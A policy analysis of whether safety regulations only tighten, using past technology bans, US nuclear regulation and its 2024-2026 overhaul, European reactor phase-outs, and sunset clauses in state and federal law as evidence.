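Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, and the resulting children can pass the changes on. Many European countries have forbidden it since the late 1990s. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos anyway and announced the birth of twins in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The United States blocks clinical trials through a clause in an annual spending law, and Congress has repeatedly renewed the clause.

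### Why some bans ended and others did not

| Technology | Who imposed the ban | Condition for ending it | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, voluntarily | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | 7 months | Compulsory guidelines, relaxed from 1978 |
| Gain-of-function research | US government | A new policy | 3 years | Special review, then a broader ban |
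| New GM crops | European governments, informally | Rules on labelling and tracing | About 6 years | Strict approval rules, with exemptions from 2028 |
| Supersonic flight over land | FAA | None | 53 years so far | A proposed noise limit |
| Nuclear tests | US, Britain and Soviet Union | None binding; they were negotiating a treaty | Under 3 years | A treaty ban on all but underground tests, 63 years so far |
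| Human reproductive cloning | National governments | Usually none | Up to about 25 years so far | Still banned |
| Heritable genome editing | National governments | Usually none in law | Over 25 years so far in some countries | Still banned |

These seven cases are a small, hand-picked sample. They are all famous, and people may have forgotten many pauses that began and ended without much argument. Adding Germany's 2011 reactor moratorium would make lasting bans look more common. The cases also differ in so many ways that we can use them to suggest explanations but not to test them.

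A stated condition for ending a ban seems to help most when somebody can meet it by finishing a task. European governments could pass a labelling law, and American officials could adopt a research policy, even if they were years late. But nobody can bring about broad social agreement on genome editing by a set date. Similarly, Barnett expects an AI pause to run on because he knows of no way to prove that an advanced system is safe.

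Being able to learn during a ban mattered a great deal for recombinant DNA, but it does not guarantee that a ban will end. The FAA always allowed supersonic test flights, and scientists have cloned animals and edited genes in adult patients for years. Knowledge has improved in all these fields, but the bans on creating cloned or gene-edited children remain.

Commercial demand fits the record better. Drug companies wanted recombinant DNA to make products such as insulin, seed companies wanted gene-edited crops, and aircraft companies wanted to fly faster than sound. Cloned children have almost no market, and armies had a substitute for atmospheric tests. Gain-of-function research has few commercial backers, which may have made it easier to restrict again. But companies seldom invest in products they cannot legally sell, so weak demand can be a result of a ban as well as a reason it lasts.

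Whether a ban ends also depends partly on whether people object to the technology because it is risky or because they think it is wrong. Better safety data could persuade someone who fears that a cloned child would be born ill, but not someone who thinks that copying a person is immoral. But this doesn't explain every case. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests has lasted 63 years, although the objection was largely about fallout. The EU has loosened some of its rules on GM crops, although many Europeans had moral objections to them.

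None of the lasting bans is clear evidence of lock-in, because none has plainly outlived its support or its original reason. Fallout is still dangerous, and neither cloning nor embryo editing is safe enough for making children. The supersonic ban comes closest, since the FAA now calls it outdated. The agency is replacing it through ordinary rulemaking, though the ban would have looked permanent in 2024.

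## Is nuclear power a case of rules that only tightened?

The supersonic ban held back a small industry, but many governments once expected nuclear power to supply much of the world's electricity. Barnett argues that American regulators made reactors so expensive that their rules amounted to a ban. The timing seems to support him. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though little radiation escaped. Nobody in the United States then began building another reactor until 2009, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

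### How the rules tightened

Large doses of radiation cause cancer. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few hundred millirem, it is far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a given cancer. For comparison, a chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem. Regulators deal with the uncertainty at low doses by using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose down to zero.

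A common estimate is that 100,000 millirem raises a person's risk of dying of cancer by about 5 percentage points. On the linear model, if a million people each received 10 millirem, about five would die of it, but no survey could distinguish those deaths from the many thousands caused by other cancers.

Under the model, no dose is completely safe, so every reduction does some good. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has regulated American reactors since 1975, therefore sets maximum doses and also requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA sets no fixed point at which reductions can stop. If one filter halves a plant's emissions, a second can halve what is left, and a third can halve it again.

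How strict this requirement is depends on what "reasonably" means. Critics such as the engineer Jack Devanney argue that in practice it means whatever the industry can afford. If they are right, the rules would tighten even without a scare. If a better design made reactors cheaper, regulators could tell operators to spend the savings on lower doses, and nuclear power would never undercut its rivals.

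But a regulator can limit how far exposure must be reduced by putting a price on radiation. In 1975 the NRC told designers to add equipment that reduced the public's exposure if it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is 1,000 millirem to one person, or 100 millirem to each of ten. The NRC now uses more than $5,000, but most of the increase is inflation. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the nuclear industry, says people wrongly think ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") requires the lowest possible dose at any cost (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*).

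ALARA also deals with routine exposure, while many of the most expensive requirements of the 1970s and 1980s were meant to prevent accidents. These were especially expensive when they arrived halfway through construction. A company needed one licence to start building and another to operate, and it could start with an unfinished design. The NRC could require changes until the company had the second licence. Moving a cable, which costs little on a drawing, may mean knocking down a finished wall in a half-built plant, repeating the safety analysis and paying interest on billions of dollars while the work waits.

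Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* argues that this power raised costs more than any other regulatory instrument after Three Mile Island. NRC officials also had the usual reason to use it, since they risked more blame for an accident than for an expensive plant. But some of the new requirements responded to real failures. Even the libertarian Cato Institute cites one, a 1975 fire that burned a room full of cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

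### How much did safety rules add to the cost?

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. They used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its builders finished it overnight and paid no interest.

American reactor costs rose steeply both before and after the Three Mile Island accident. Among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, the cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from $600–900 to about $1,800–2,500 in 2010 dollars. The median cost of reactors still under construction in 1979 was 2.8 times that of the earlier plants. Plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200, according to Pielke.

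Costs were already rising before the 1979 accident, so the accident did not start the problem. Regulation could still have contributed, because regulators were adding requirements in the early 1970s. Other factors also raised costs from the beginning. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* describes a government estimate that nuclear plant costs rose 15 to 20 percent in the year to March 1968. Labour and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points of that rise, and higher borrowing costs for some of the rest. Coal and oil plants faced some of the same increases.

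Lovering and colleagues found that costs rose much less in many other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. If they are right, the rise in American costs is due more to American institutions, including the nuclear regulator, than to what reactor safety requires.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, disputed this conclusion. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit. The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. They also objected to the use of overnight cost, which excludes interest, because interest is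 a large part of a reactor's cost.

If a company spends $5 billion on a plant evenly over five years and pays 8 percent interest, it owes about $6.1 billion when the plant opens. If the same work takes twelve years, it owes about $8.2 billion. The overnight cost, which leaves out interest, is $5 billion in both cases, so it misses much of the harm from delays, including delays that regulators cause. On this point, the critics' objection strengthens the case against American regulation.

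Their other objections weaken the case that the NRC drove up costs. If costs rose almost everywhere, under many different regulators, something besides the NRC was probably pushing them up. Koomey and colleagues think the main reason is that companies build reactors one at a time on site, while factories make solar panels by the million. They accept that Three Mile Island led to costly new requirements, but note that utilities had already made 40 percent of American cancellations before the accident. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, also finds that costs switched from falling to rising in the late 1960s and 1970s.

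Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the causes directly in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They first found that American builders had not saved money by repeating a design. The first plant built was the cheapest for three of the four most common designs, and among the cheapest for the fourth.

They then divided the cost of one standard plant into 61 items and followed each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase. According to a 1988 government database, these costs were due to new safety rules and the industry's rushed reaction to them, as well as constant redesign, rigid quality checks and low morale. The database gives no estimate of how much each one contributed.

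Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the direct cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor. It more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site, another 30 percent or so to research and redesign, and the rest to workers becoming less productive for other reasons. Between 1976 and 1987, steel installed per hour of labour fell by about 40 percent and concrete by about 50 percent. A survey of workers at six plants found that they were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

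The 30 percent figure covers only direct interference from regulation, and only for the containment building, which made up 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant. People sometimes misquote it as the share of all nuclear costs that regulation causes. Some redesigns were also meant to improve safety, and some of the waiting may have been an indirect result of new rules. Regulation was clearly a large cause of the cost increase, but nobody has shown that it was the main one.

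Costs are also an indirect measure of how strict the rules were. They can rise because a company wastes money while the rules stay the same, and they can barely rise when a regulator tightens a rule before construction starts.

### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany abolished nuclear power by law. It had decided to close its plants before the 2011 moratorium, though Barnett cites the moratorium as a temporary ban that a government made permanent.

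In 2002 a German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new reactors and gave each existing one a fixed amount of electricity left to produce, so the last would close in about 2022. Angela Merkel's government loosened this law in 2010 by extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension for three months and the authorities shut the oldest reactors for safety checks.

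Eight of Germany's reactors never reopened, and in June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. In 2013 a court ruled that the state of Hesse had shut two of the eight unlawfully because it had not given their owner a hearing, but by then parliament had made the closures permanent.

The moratorium therefore ended a brief period of loosening and returned Germany to roughly the timetable of 2002. It is still a clear case of a government replacing a temporary measure with a permanent one. The vote was so lopsided that public agreement explains the result better than any obstacle to repeal.

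By 2023 that agreement had weakened. Russia had cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany, and parliament had kept the last three reactors open for an extra three and a half months. When they closed on 15 April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought the decision was wrong and 34 percent thought it was right. The Greens used their place in the governing coalition to block a longer extension. The utilities, which had stopped ordering fuel and planned their staffing around closure, showed little interest in continuing.

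Germany could repeal its ban with an ordinary law, but repeal would not bring back the reactors, which their owners are dismantling. Reactor closures also limited the effect of repeal in Belgium. A 2003 law there banned new plants and limited existing ones to 40 years of operation. In May 2025 parliament repealed it by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Three of the country's seven reactors had already closed, and two more closed before the end of the year.

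### Earlier loosening in the United States

Several American states have also repealed nuclear bans. Wisconsin did so in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois first exempted small reactors from its 1987 ban and then lifted the rest in January 2026. Most of these laws had prohibited new plants until the federal government had a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste. The legislatures repealed them even though it still has none.

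These repeals are weaker evidence about safety rules than they look. Federal law leaves radiation safety to the NRC, and the Supreme Court upheld California's ban in 1983 because the state said its concern was economic. California still has the ban. The states that repealed theirs also gave up little at the time, because few companies wanted to build there.

The NRC had begun to limit its own requirements much earlier. In the 1980s it adopted a rule allowing it to order most changes to licensed plants only if they substantially improved safety and were worth their cost. It also adopted general safety goals and later used estimates of accident probability to decide which requirements mattered most, an approach known as risk-informed regulation. A 2004 rule lets operators apply looser requirements to equipment whose failure would hardly affect the risk of an accident.

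American reactors started with 40-year licences, and since 2000 the NRC has also given most of them another 20 years. Some are now licensed to run for 80 years. POWER, a trade magazine, reports that the agency renewed 18 licences in the year to May 2026, covering about 17 gigawatts of capacity. A renewal lets a plant stay open without necessarily relaxing the rules its operator must follow, so it is better evidence that the regulator is willing to keep plants running than that the rules have weakened.

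After Fukushima the NRC tightened its rules again and ordered plants to buy extra emergency equipment. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to drop a requirement from a planned follow-up rule that operators protect that equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes. The agency's partial retreat from its plans after the disaster is much what Higgs would have expected.

### The overhaul since 2024

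Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to write a mission statement that considered the benefits of nuclear power. It also reduced some of the fees applicants pay for their reviews, though the NRC must still recover most of its budget from the industry.

President Trump went much further in May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300. It required the NRC to revise all its regulations, reconsider its radiation model and decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the deadlines for the revised regulations as nine months for proposals and 18 months, or 23 November 2026, for final rules.

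In March 2026 officials said they would meet that date, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), but they missed it. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as expecting the work to continue "well into next year". The planned dates in the table come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (September 2026).

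| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deleting some procedural rules | Final, November 2025 |
| Expiry dates for some regulations | Final, January 2026, with part withdrawn |
| More flexible compulsory hearings on licences | Final, April 2026 |
| Use of test data from government reactor projects | Final, October 2026 |
| Faster hearings when somebody contests a licence | Final, October 2026 |
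| Fewer reviews by the reactor safety committee | Issued in November 2026, open for comment until 17 December |
| Security, microreactors, environmental reviews | Proposed; final rules planned for January and February 2027 |
| Radiation protection, including the end of ALARA | Proposed; final rule planned for 17 February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed; final rule planned for 26 February 2027 |

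The finished rules mostly change procedure. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls the October rule on test data the first major change to reactor regulations under the order, but applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements. Under the new hearing rule, hearings start while staff are still reviewing an application, and most are meant to finish in about a year instead of several. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that this rule does not change the standards for getting a licence either.

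Faster procedures can still weaken a safety regime if they remove a check that would have caught a mistake. Congress created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, to advise on reactor hazards. The November rule directs the committee toward new designs and important safety questions. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investment newsletter, says this would end its compulsory review of 85 licence renewals. The committee's chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

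The proposal to drop ALARA would loosen an actual safety standard. Maximum doses would stay the same, at 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers, and operators would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. Nieh says the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA.

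Lyman told McDermott that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses. The NRC wants to raise its standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated for an imaginary person living at the plant's boundary. On the linear model, receiving the extra 15 millirem every year for 40 years would raise a person's risk of dying of cancer by about 3 in 10,000. The NRC expects actual doses to be much lower, because people live further away and the emissions disperse.

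Workers may have more to lose if the United States drops ALARA. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average limit of 2,000 millirem a year for them, well under half the American maximum. The NRC once decided that adopting the lower limit was not worthwhile because workers' doses were already below it. ALARA was one reason their doses were that low. Kathryn Higley, who heads the American council on radiation protection, says the country may need to adopt the international limit if it drops ALARA. She also sees a case for change, since a respirator that protects a worker from a tiny dose can cause dangerous heat stress.

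The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says that Trump's orders have compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now submit its rules to the White House for approval. Nieh rejects this and says the agency still makes its own decisions. It is too early to measure any effect on accidents, which are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence of safety.

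### Does a late reversal count against the ratchet?

Even if courts overturn everything the NRC has done since 2025, nuclear power is still a counterexample to the strict version of the ratchet claim, that safety rules never loosen. Belgium repealed a ban on new plants, and the NRC relaxed its rules for less important equipment more than 20 years ago.

Nuclear power gives considerable support to the claim that safety rules tend to tighten. From the late 1960s to the 1980s, American requirements mostly grew, and later relaxations removed only some of them. Nobody seems to have counted how often the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tightened and loosened its rules over its whole history, so the size of the imbalance is unknown. Even if the NRC adopts all its current proposals, a company building a reactor will probably still have to satisfy many more requirements than one did in 1968.

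The lock-in version is harder to judge, because the United States never banned reactors. The NRC licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and they began operating in 2023 and 2024. Slow growth in electricity demand and cheap natural gas also discouraged construction for much of the time since 1979. If regulation still amounted to a ban, as Barnett believes, the present overhaul suggests that such a regime can be undone, but that this can take more than 40 years, well beyond his ten-year threshold. The reversal came in response to much higher demand for power from data centres and other users, rather than new evidence that settled the argument about low doses of radiation.

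Repealing the rules also doesn't restore an industry that has shrunk under them. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, workers at Vogtle and an abandoned project in South Carolina placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate in industry guidelines. One likely reason was a lack of training, as the United States had built hardly any reactors for decades.

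## Do sunset clauses end the rules they are attached to?

A sunset clause gives a rule an end date, so the people who want to keep the rule must win a vote to renew it. America's nuclear rules had no end date and could stay in force without a vote.

### How an end date changes the vote

The House, the Senate and the president can each normally block the repeal of a permanent federal law. If the law has an end date, any one of them can end it by blocking its renewal. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that the two kinds of law differ only in what happens if nobody acts, but that this difference matters a great deal because passing a law is hard.

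The first Congress debated whether a tax on imports should have an end date. Some members thought it unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block a repeal. James Madison, who wanted an end date, won the argument.

Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70 percent chance of supporting a law ten years after it passes, and that they decide independently. If the law is permanent, it ends only if all three oppose it, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 percent. If it has a ten-year sunset, it survives only if all three support it, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. The sunset therefore raises the chance that the law ends from about 3 percent to about 66 percent.

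Actual laws survive far more often than that, partly because lawmakers can change a law instead of dropping it. In the earlier model of two veto players, a scare left a rule at a strictness of 75. One player wanted 40 and the other 60, but neither thought the matter worth reopening. A sunset would force them to reopen it, because without renewal the rule would lapse and strictness would fall to 0. If they have time to negotiate, they will settle somewhere between 40 and 60, which undoes the effect of the scare. But if they are in a hurry, they will renew the rule unchanged, because both prefer 75 to 0.

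### A Texas review, step by step

A sunset clause can apply to one law, or a general sunset law can put many agencies on a schedule of reviews. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) uses Texas as its example of a general law. Texas reviews most of the 134 agencies and other bodies on its schedule every 12 years. Ten legislators and two members of the public run the reviews, with a permanent staff.

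The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the review process for agencies whose future the legislature will decide in 2027. Each agency first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then investigate, take confidential comments from the public, and publish a report. They ask whether Texas still needs the agency, whether less burdensome rules could protect people, and whether closing the agency would cause the federal government to intervene.

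The commission holds a public hearing on the staff report and votes on its recommendations at a second meeting. These go into a bill that would keep the agency going, typically for another 12 years. Legislators can amend or reject this bill like any other, and the governor can veto it. If no bill becomes law, the agency closes, though it may take up to a year to wind down. A few bodies, such as river authorities, go through the review but cannot be abolished this way.

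Closing an agency often leaves its rules in place. Texas had carried out 603 sunset reviews by 2025, according to the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. It abolished 42 agencies and programmes (7 percent) outright, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their work into other agencies. In 2025, for example, the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission end but passed a separate law that gave the lottery to the state's licensing department.

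Reviews can also loosen rules without closing anything. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, they led Texas to drop 68 kinds of licence, registration and permit for low-risk occupations such as training guard dogs. More than 100,000 people and businesses held them.

### What happened in the states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. By 1982, 35 other states had followed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011). The US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a federal version in 1978, but it never became law.

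By 1990, 12 of the 36 states had stopped using sunset reviews. They complained that the reviews took too much time and money, attracted many lobbyists and few citizens, and led to fewer agency closures than they had expected. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than they saved, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

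Texas nearly abolished its sunset law in 1993. McNeely's *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* describes how Governor Ann Richards turned against the law when lobbyists used the review of the state's insurance regulator to attack her reforms there. She called the process "the lobbyists' full-employment act". A bill to continue an agency must pass for the agency to survive, so legislators and lobbyists load it with proposals that committees would otherwise have blocked.

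McNeely reports that between 1976 and 1989, states closed about 13 percent of the agencies they reviewed. An agency that faced that risk every 12 years would have about a two-in-three chance of surviving three reviews. In Texas and most other states, most of the agencies that closed were minor.

Many of the closures came early. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* reports 271 closures by 1982 and 325 by January 1989. That is about 45 a year in the first six years and about eight a year afterward, although the totals come from different surveys. Closing agencies did not necessarily make government smaller. Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law and created 104 new ones.

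Daniels tested a theory that governments have to end old policies before they can adopt new ones. He ranked 48 states by how quickly they usually adopted new policies, and found that the usually slow states had been the quickest to pass sunset laws. His explanation is that states with strong, professional legislatures already supervised their agencies well and needed sunset laws less.

Another of his tests seems to contradict this, but two columns in its table appear to be swapped. As printed, the table shows states with sunset laws as the more innovative group. The ranks of 48 states must average 24.5, and they do so only if the columns are switched. The corrected table agrees with his other result, and neither supports the theory.

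### The threat of closure

Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 more recent reviews in 11 states. The states ended 104 of the boards and laws they reviewed, or 21 percent. But Ohio accounted for 79 of these, because it reviews large numbers of small boards and temporary committees. The other ten states ended 11 percent of what they reviewed, and four of them ended nothing.

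Legislators keep paying for sunset reviews even though the reviews lead to few closures. Baugus and Bose first suspected that politicians use sunsets to extract donations from worried professions, but they found only weak signs of this. They now think sunsets mainly help legislatures bargain with governors.

A governor runs the state's agencies all year, while most state legislators work part-time. Legislators who dislike what an agency is doing can threaten its budget, but the agency usually belongs to a large department that they cannot leave without funds. A sunset clause lets them threaten that agency alone. They seldom have to carry out the threat, because agencies make concessions to get renewed. In a small sample of reports that Baugus and Bose read, seven boards or laws survived with significant changes or recommendations, five survived without them, and two ended.

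Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, reaches a similar conclusion from state budgets. In a simple comparison, he found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. In a fuller analysis, he found that sunset laws reduced spending, apparently because legislators supervised officials more closely, not because they closed agencies.

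If this account is right, counting closures understates the effect of sunsets, and sunsets do not consistently loosen rules. A review moves an agency toward what the legislature wants, which is sometimes stricter regulation.

### Do sunsets help laws pass?

An end date may also help a law pass, since opponents give up less by accepting a temporary law. If so, sunset clauses could add rules as well as remove them.

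In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) examined 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the 2007 to 2009 Congress. About 13 percent of the bills with time limits became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones. This gap does not show that time limits caused bills to pass, because Congress can hardly refuse to pass some temporary bills, such as those that fund the government for a year.

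To isolate the effect of a sunset on a bill's passage, Fagan and Bilgel needed a factor that influences whether a legislator adds a sunset but doesn't otherwise affect whether the bill passes. They used the legislator's number of children, and estimated that a sunset raises a bill's chance of passing by 60 percent, which would turn a 5 percent chance into an 8 percent chance. The estimate depends on the doubtful assumption that the number of children isn't related to passage in any other way. Legislators with more children may also be older or more senior, for example, and senior legislators get more bills passed.

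In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) ran an experiment with 1,639 American adults recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about one proposed health law, which was liberal, conservative or neutral. At random, the law either had no end date or expired after five years unless Congress renewed it or, in a third version, unless the health department certified that it had worked.

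Neither kind of sunset significantly changed average support. Both made liberals significantly more favourable to conservative laws, but neither made conservatives more favourable to liberal ones. This result is tentative because the sample had 857 liberals and only 556 conservatives, which made an effect among conservatives harder to detect. Legislators, who bargain as part of their job, may also react differently from ordinary people reading about drug policy.

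Participants also thought Congress was less likely to keep a failed law if it had an end date, but an end date did little to change their overall support for a law.

### The claim that sunsets make states richer

The most striking claim for sunsets is that reviews of agencies raised GDP per head by 27 to 60 percent over time. *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works, reports this result from Quandt and Jones (2026), *An Iridescent Sunset*. The study compared states before and after they adopted sunset laws with states that had not adopted them, using data that *New Research* says run from 1963 to 2022.

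Even the lower figure is hard to believe. A 27 percent gain within ten years would add about 2.4 percentage points a year to growth, more than doubling the usual American rate of around 2 percent. The gain is also far larger than what reviews save. Texas estimates that its reviews have saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or about $35 per current resident, while a 27 percent gain is roughly $9,000 per resident. Reviews could help the private economy in ways that Texas doesn't count, but closing a few minor boards is unlikely to explain the gap.

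The method assumes that, without sunset laws, the adopting states would have grown at the same rate as similar states. Rising oil prices are an obvious reason to doubt this. The oil-producing states of Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming all passed sunset laws between 1976 and 1979, and the price of oil more than doubled in 1979 and 1980. Alaska passed its law in 1977, the year its major oil pipeline opened.

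In his summary for the Archbridge Institute, another think tank, Quandt concedes that the average gain becomes meaningfully smaller when he leaves out states without a good match. A subset of states produces the largest estimates, and some groups show smaller gains or even losses. He also finds that the gains tend to level off about five years after adoption, and suggests that the first reviews clear out a backlog of low-value agencies, leaving less for later reviews to do. That fits Daniels's totals, whatever the true size of the gain.

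Quandt and Jones also looked at four states where rules expire, not just agencies. They compared each state with a weighted average of other states that had followed a similar path beforehand. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per head. Since 1991, new rules there have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. But other changes in Tennessee, such as the opening of a large General Motors car factory in 1990, may have contributed to the gain.

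Even a correct estimate would say little about safety. GDP measures what an economy produces, so it can rise while accidents become more common.

### Rules that ended on schedule

Florida's trucking law shows how a sunset clause can end regulation despite opposition from an organised industry. Since 1929 the state had controlled who could run a trucking business and what they could charge. According to a case study in the files of the Alaska Legislature, a Florida House committee reviewed the law before it was due to expire in 1980. The committee required supporters to prove that the controls were necessary and decided they had not.

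In Florida, the trucking association lobbied hard to keep the controls. The state House passed a bill to end all control of rates, while the Senate passed one that kept some regulation. The Senate appointed negotiators to settle the difference but the House did not, and the law expired on 1 July 1980. This was economic regulation, so its expiry does not count against the claim that safety regulations only tighten. Florida kept its truck safety rules and moved their enforcement to its transport department.

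The federal ban on assault weapons is a better test. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and civilian sale of many semi-automatic guns and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Supporters accepted a ten-year limit to win enough votes.

In 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal the ban, but the Senate never took up the bill. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal of the ban to a bill that it then rejected for other reasons. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never held a vote on one, so the ban expired that September without the repeal the House had sought in 1996.

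Congress had also ordered a study of the ban's effects. In 2004, researchers working for the Justice Department reported that they could not clearly attribute any of the recent fall in gun violence to the ban, partly because people could still buy large magazines made before 1994. Little suggests that this finding is why the ban expired. Still, the government knowingly let a strict rule against a physical danger expire, and Congress has not restored it. This counts against the strict version of the claim that safety regulations only tighten.

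### Powers that Congress kept renewing

Sunsets have a worse record with powers that governments acquire after an attack. The law professor Emily Berman, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics*, argued in 2013 that sunsets in counterterrorism law entrench the security measures they are supposed to limit. An end date reassures people who would otherwise oppose a sweeping new power. When the date arrives, legislators fear being blamed for the next attack if they let the power lapse. Each renewal makes the power look more normal and more carefully considered.

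The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, largely fits her argument. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a fierce debate and some short extensions, Congress renewed them in March 2006 and made 14 of them permanent, removing the sunset that had helped them pass.

One of the other two was section 215, which let the FBI get secret court orders for business records and other "tangible things". The government used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed it several times before it lapsed on 1 June 2015. A new law restored it the next day but ended the bulk collection of phone records. The deadline had given critics a chance to demand that change, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme.

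Section 215 expired for good in March 2020. The House and Senate had each voted to renew it, but in different versions, and House leaders gave up after President Trump threatened a veto. An older, narrower power to demand records took its place, though investigators could still use section 215 in cases that had begun before it expired. Congress had first granted the power for a little over four years, but repeated extensions made it last more than 18. Repeatedly extending a temporary measure is the second of Barnett's routes to an indefinite pause, although section 215 was a power to investigate people, not a limit on a dangerous technology.

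Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit how much nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, while requiring them to carry insurance. It set the law to expire after ten years, hoping that insurers would by then know enough about reactors to manage without it. Instead, Congress has renewed the law in 1966, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024. The first renewals lasted ten years, and the latest lasts 40, until the end of 2065.

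Price-Anderson has lapsed at times, but existing reactors stayed covered and companies were not trying to build new ones. Unlike most safety laws, it is defended mainly by the industry it regulates, because the limit on liability is worth a great deal to reactor owners.

### Considered endings and accidental lapses

A rule may expire because lawmakers reviewed it and chose not to renew it, or because they wanted to keep it but could not agree on the details in time. The expiry of a rule therefore doesn't by itself show that lawmakers decided to loosen it.

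Texas nearly lost its plumbing rules by accident in 2019. The Texas Tribune's *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (2019) reported that lawmakers had twice failed to pass a bill to continue the board that licensed plumbers, and had left it out of the bill they use to save such agencies. Both chambers had voted to continue regulation but could not reconcile their versions before the session ended. Governor Greg Abbott then used his disaster powers to suspend the expiry until May 2021, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Keep Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners* (2019). The legislature renewed the board in 2021.

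Idaho lost its entire rulebook in the same year. All of the state's agency rules expired every summer unless the legislature renewed them, which it had always done with a single bill. In 2019 the two chambers quarrelled over their powers to review rules and adjourned without passing the bill, so all 736 chapters were due to expire on 1 July.

Governor Brad Little used the accident to review Idaho's rules. He told agencies to reissue the rules they wanted to keep, which they could do immediately on a temporary basis. Agencies dropped 139 chapters, or about 19 percent, that they had left in place in earlier years, when renewal took no effort. They kept the other four-fifths of the rulebook, although they could have dropped all of it. The Cicero Institute considers the Idaho case too recent to evaluate fully.

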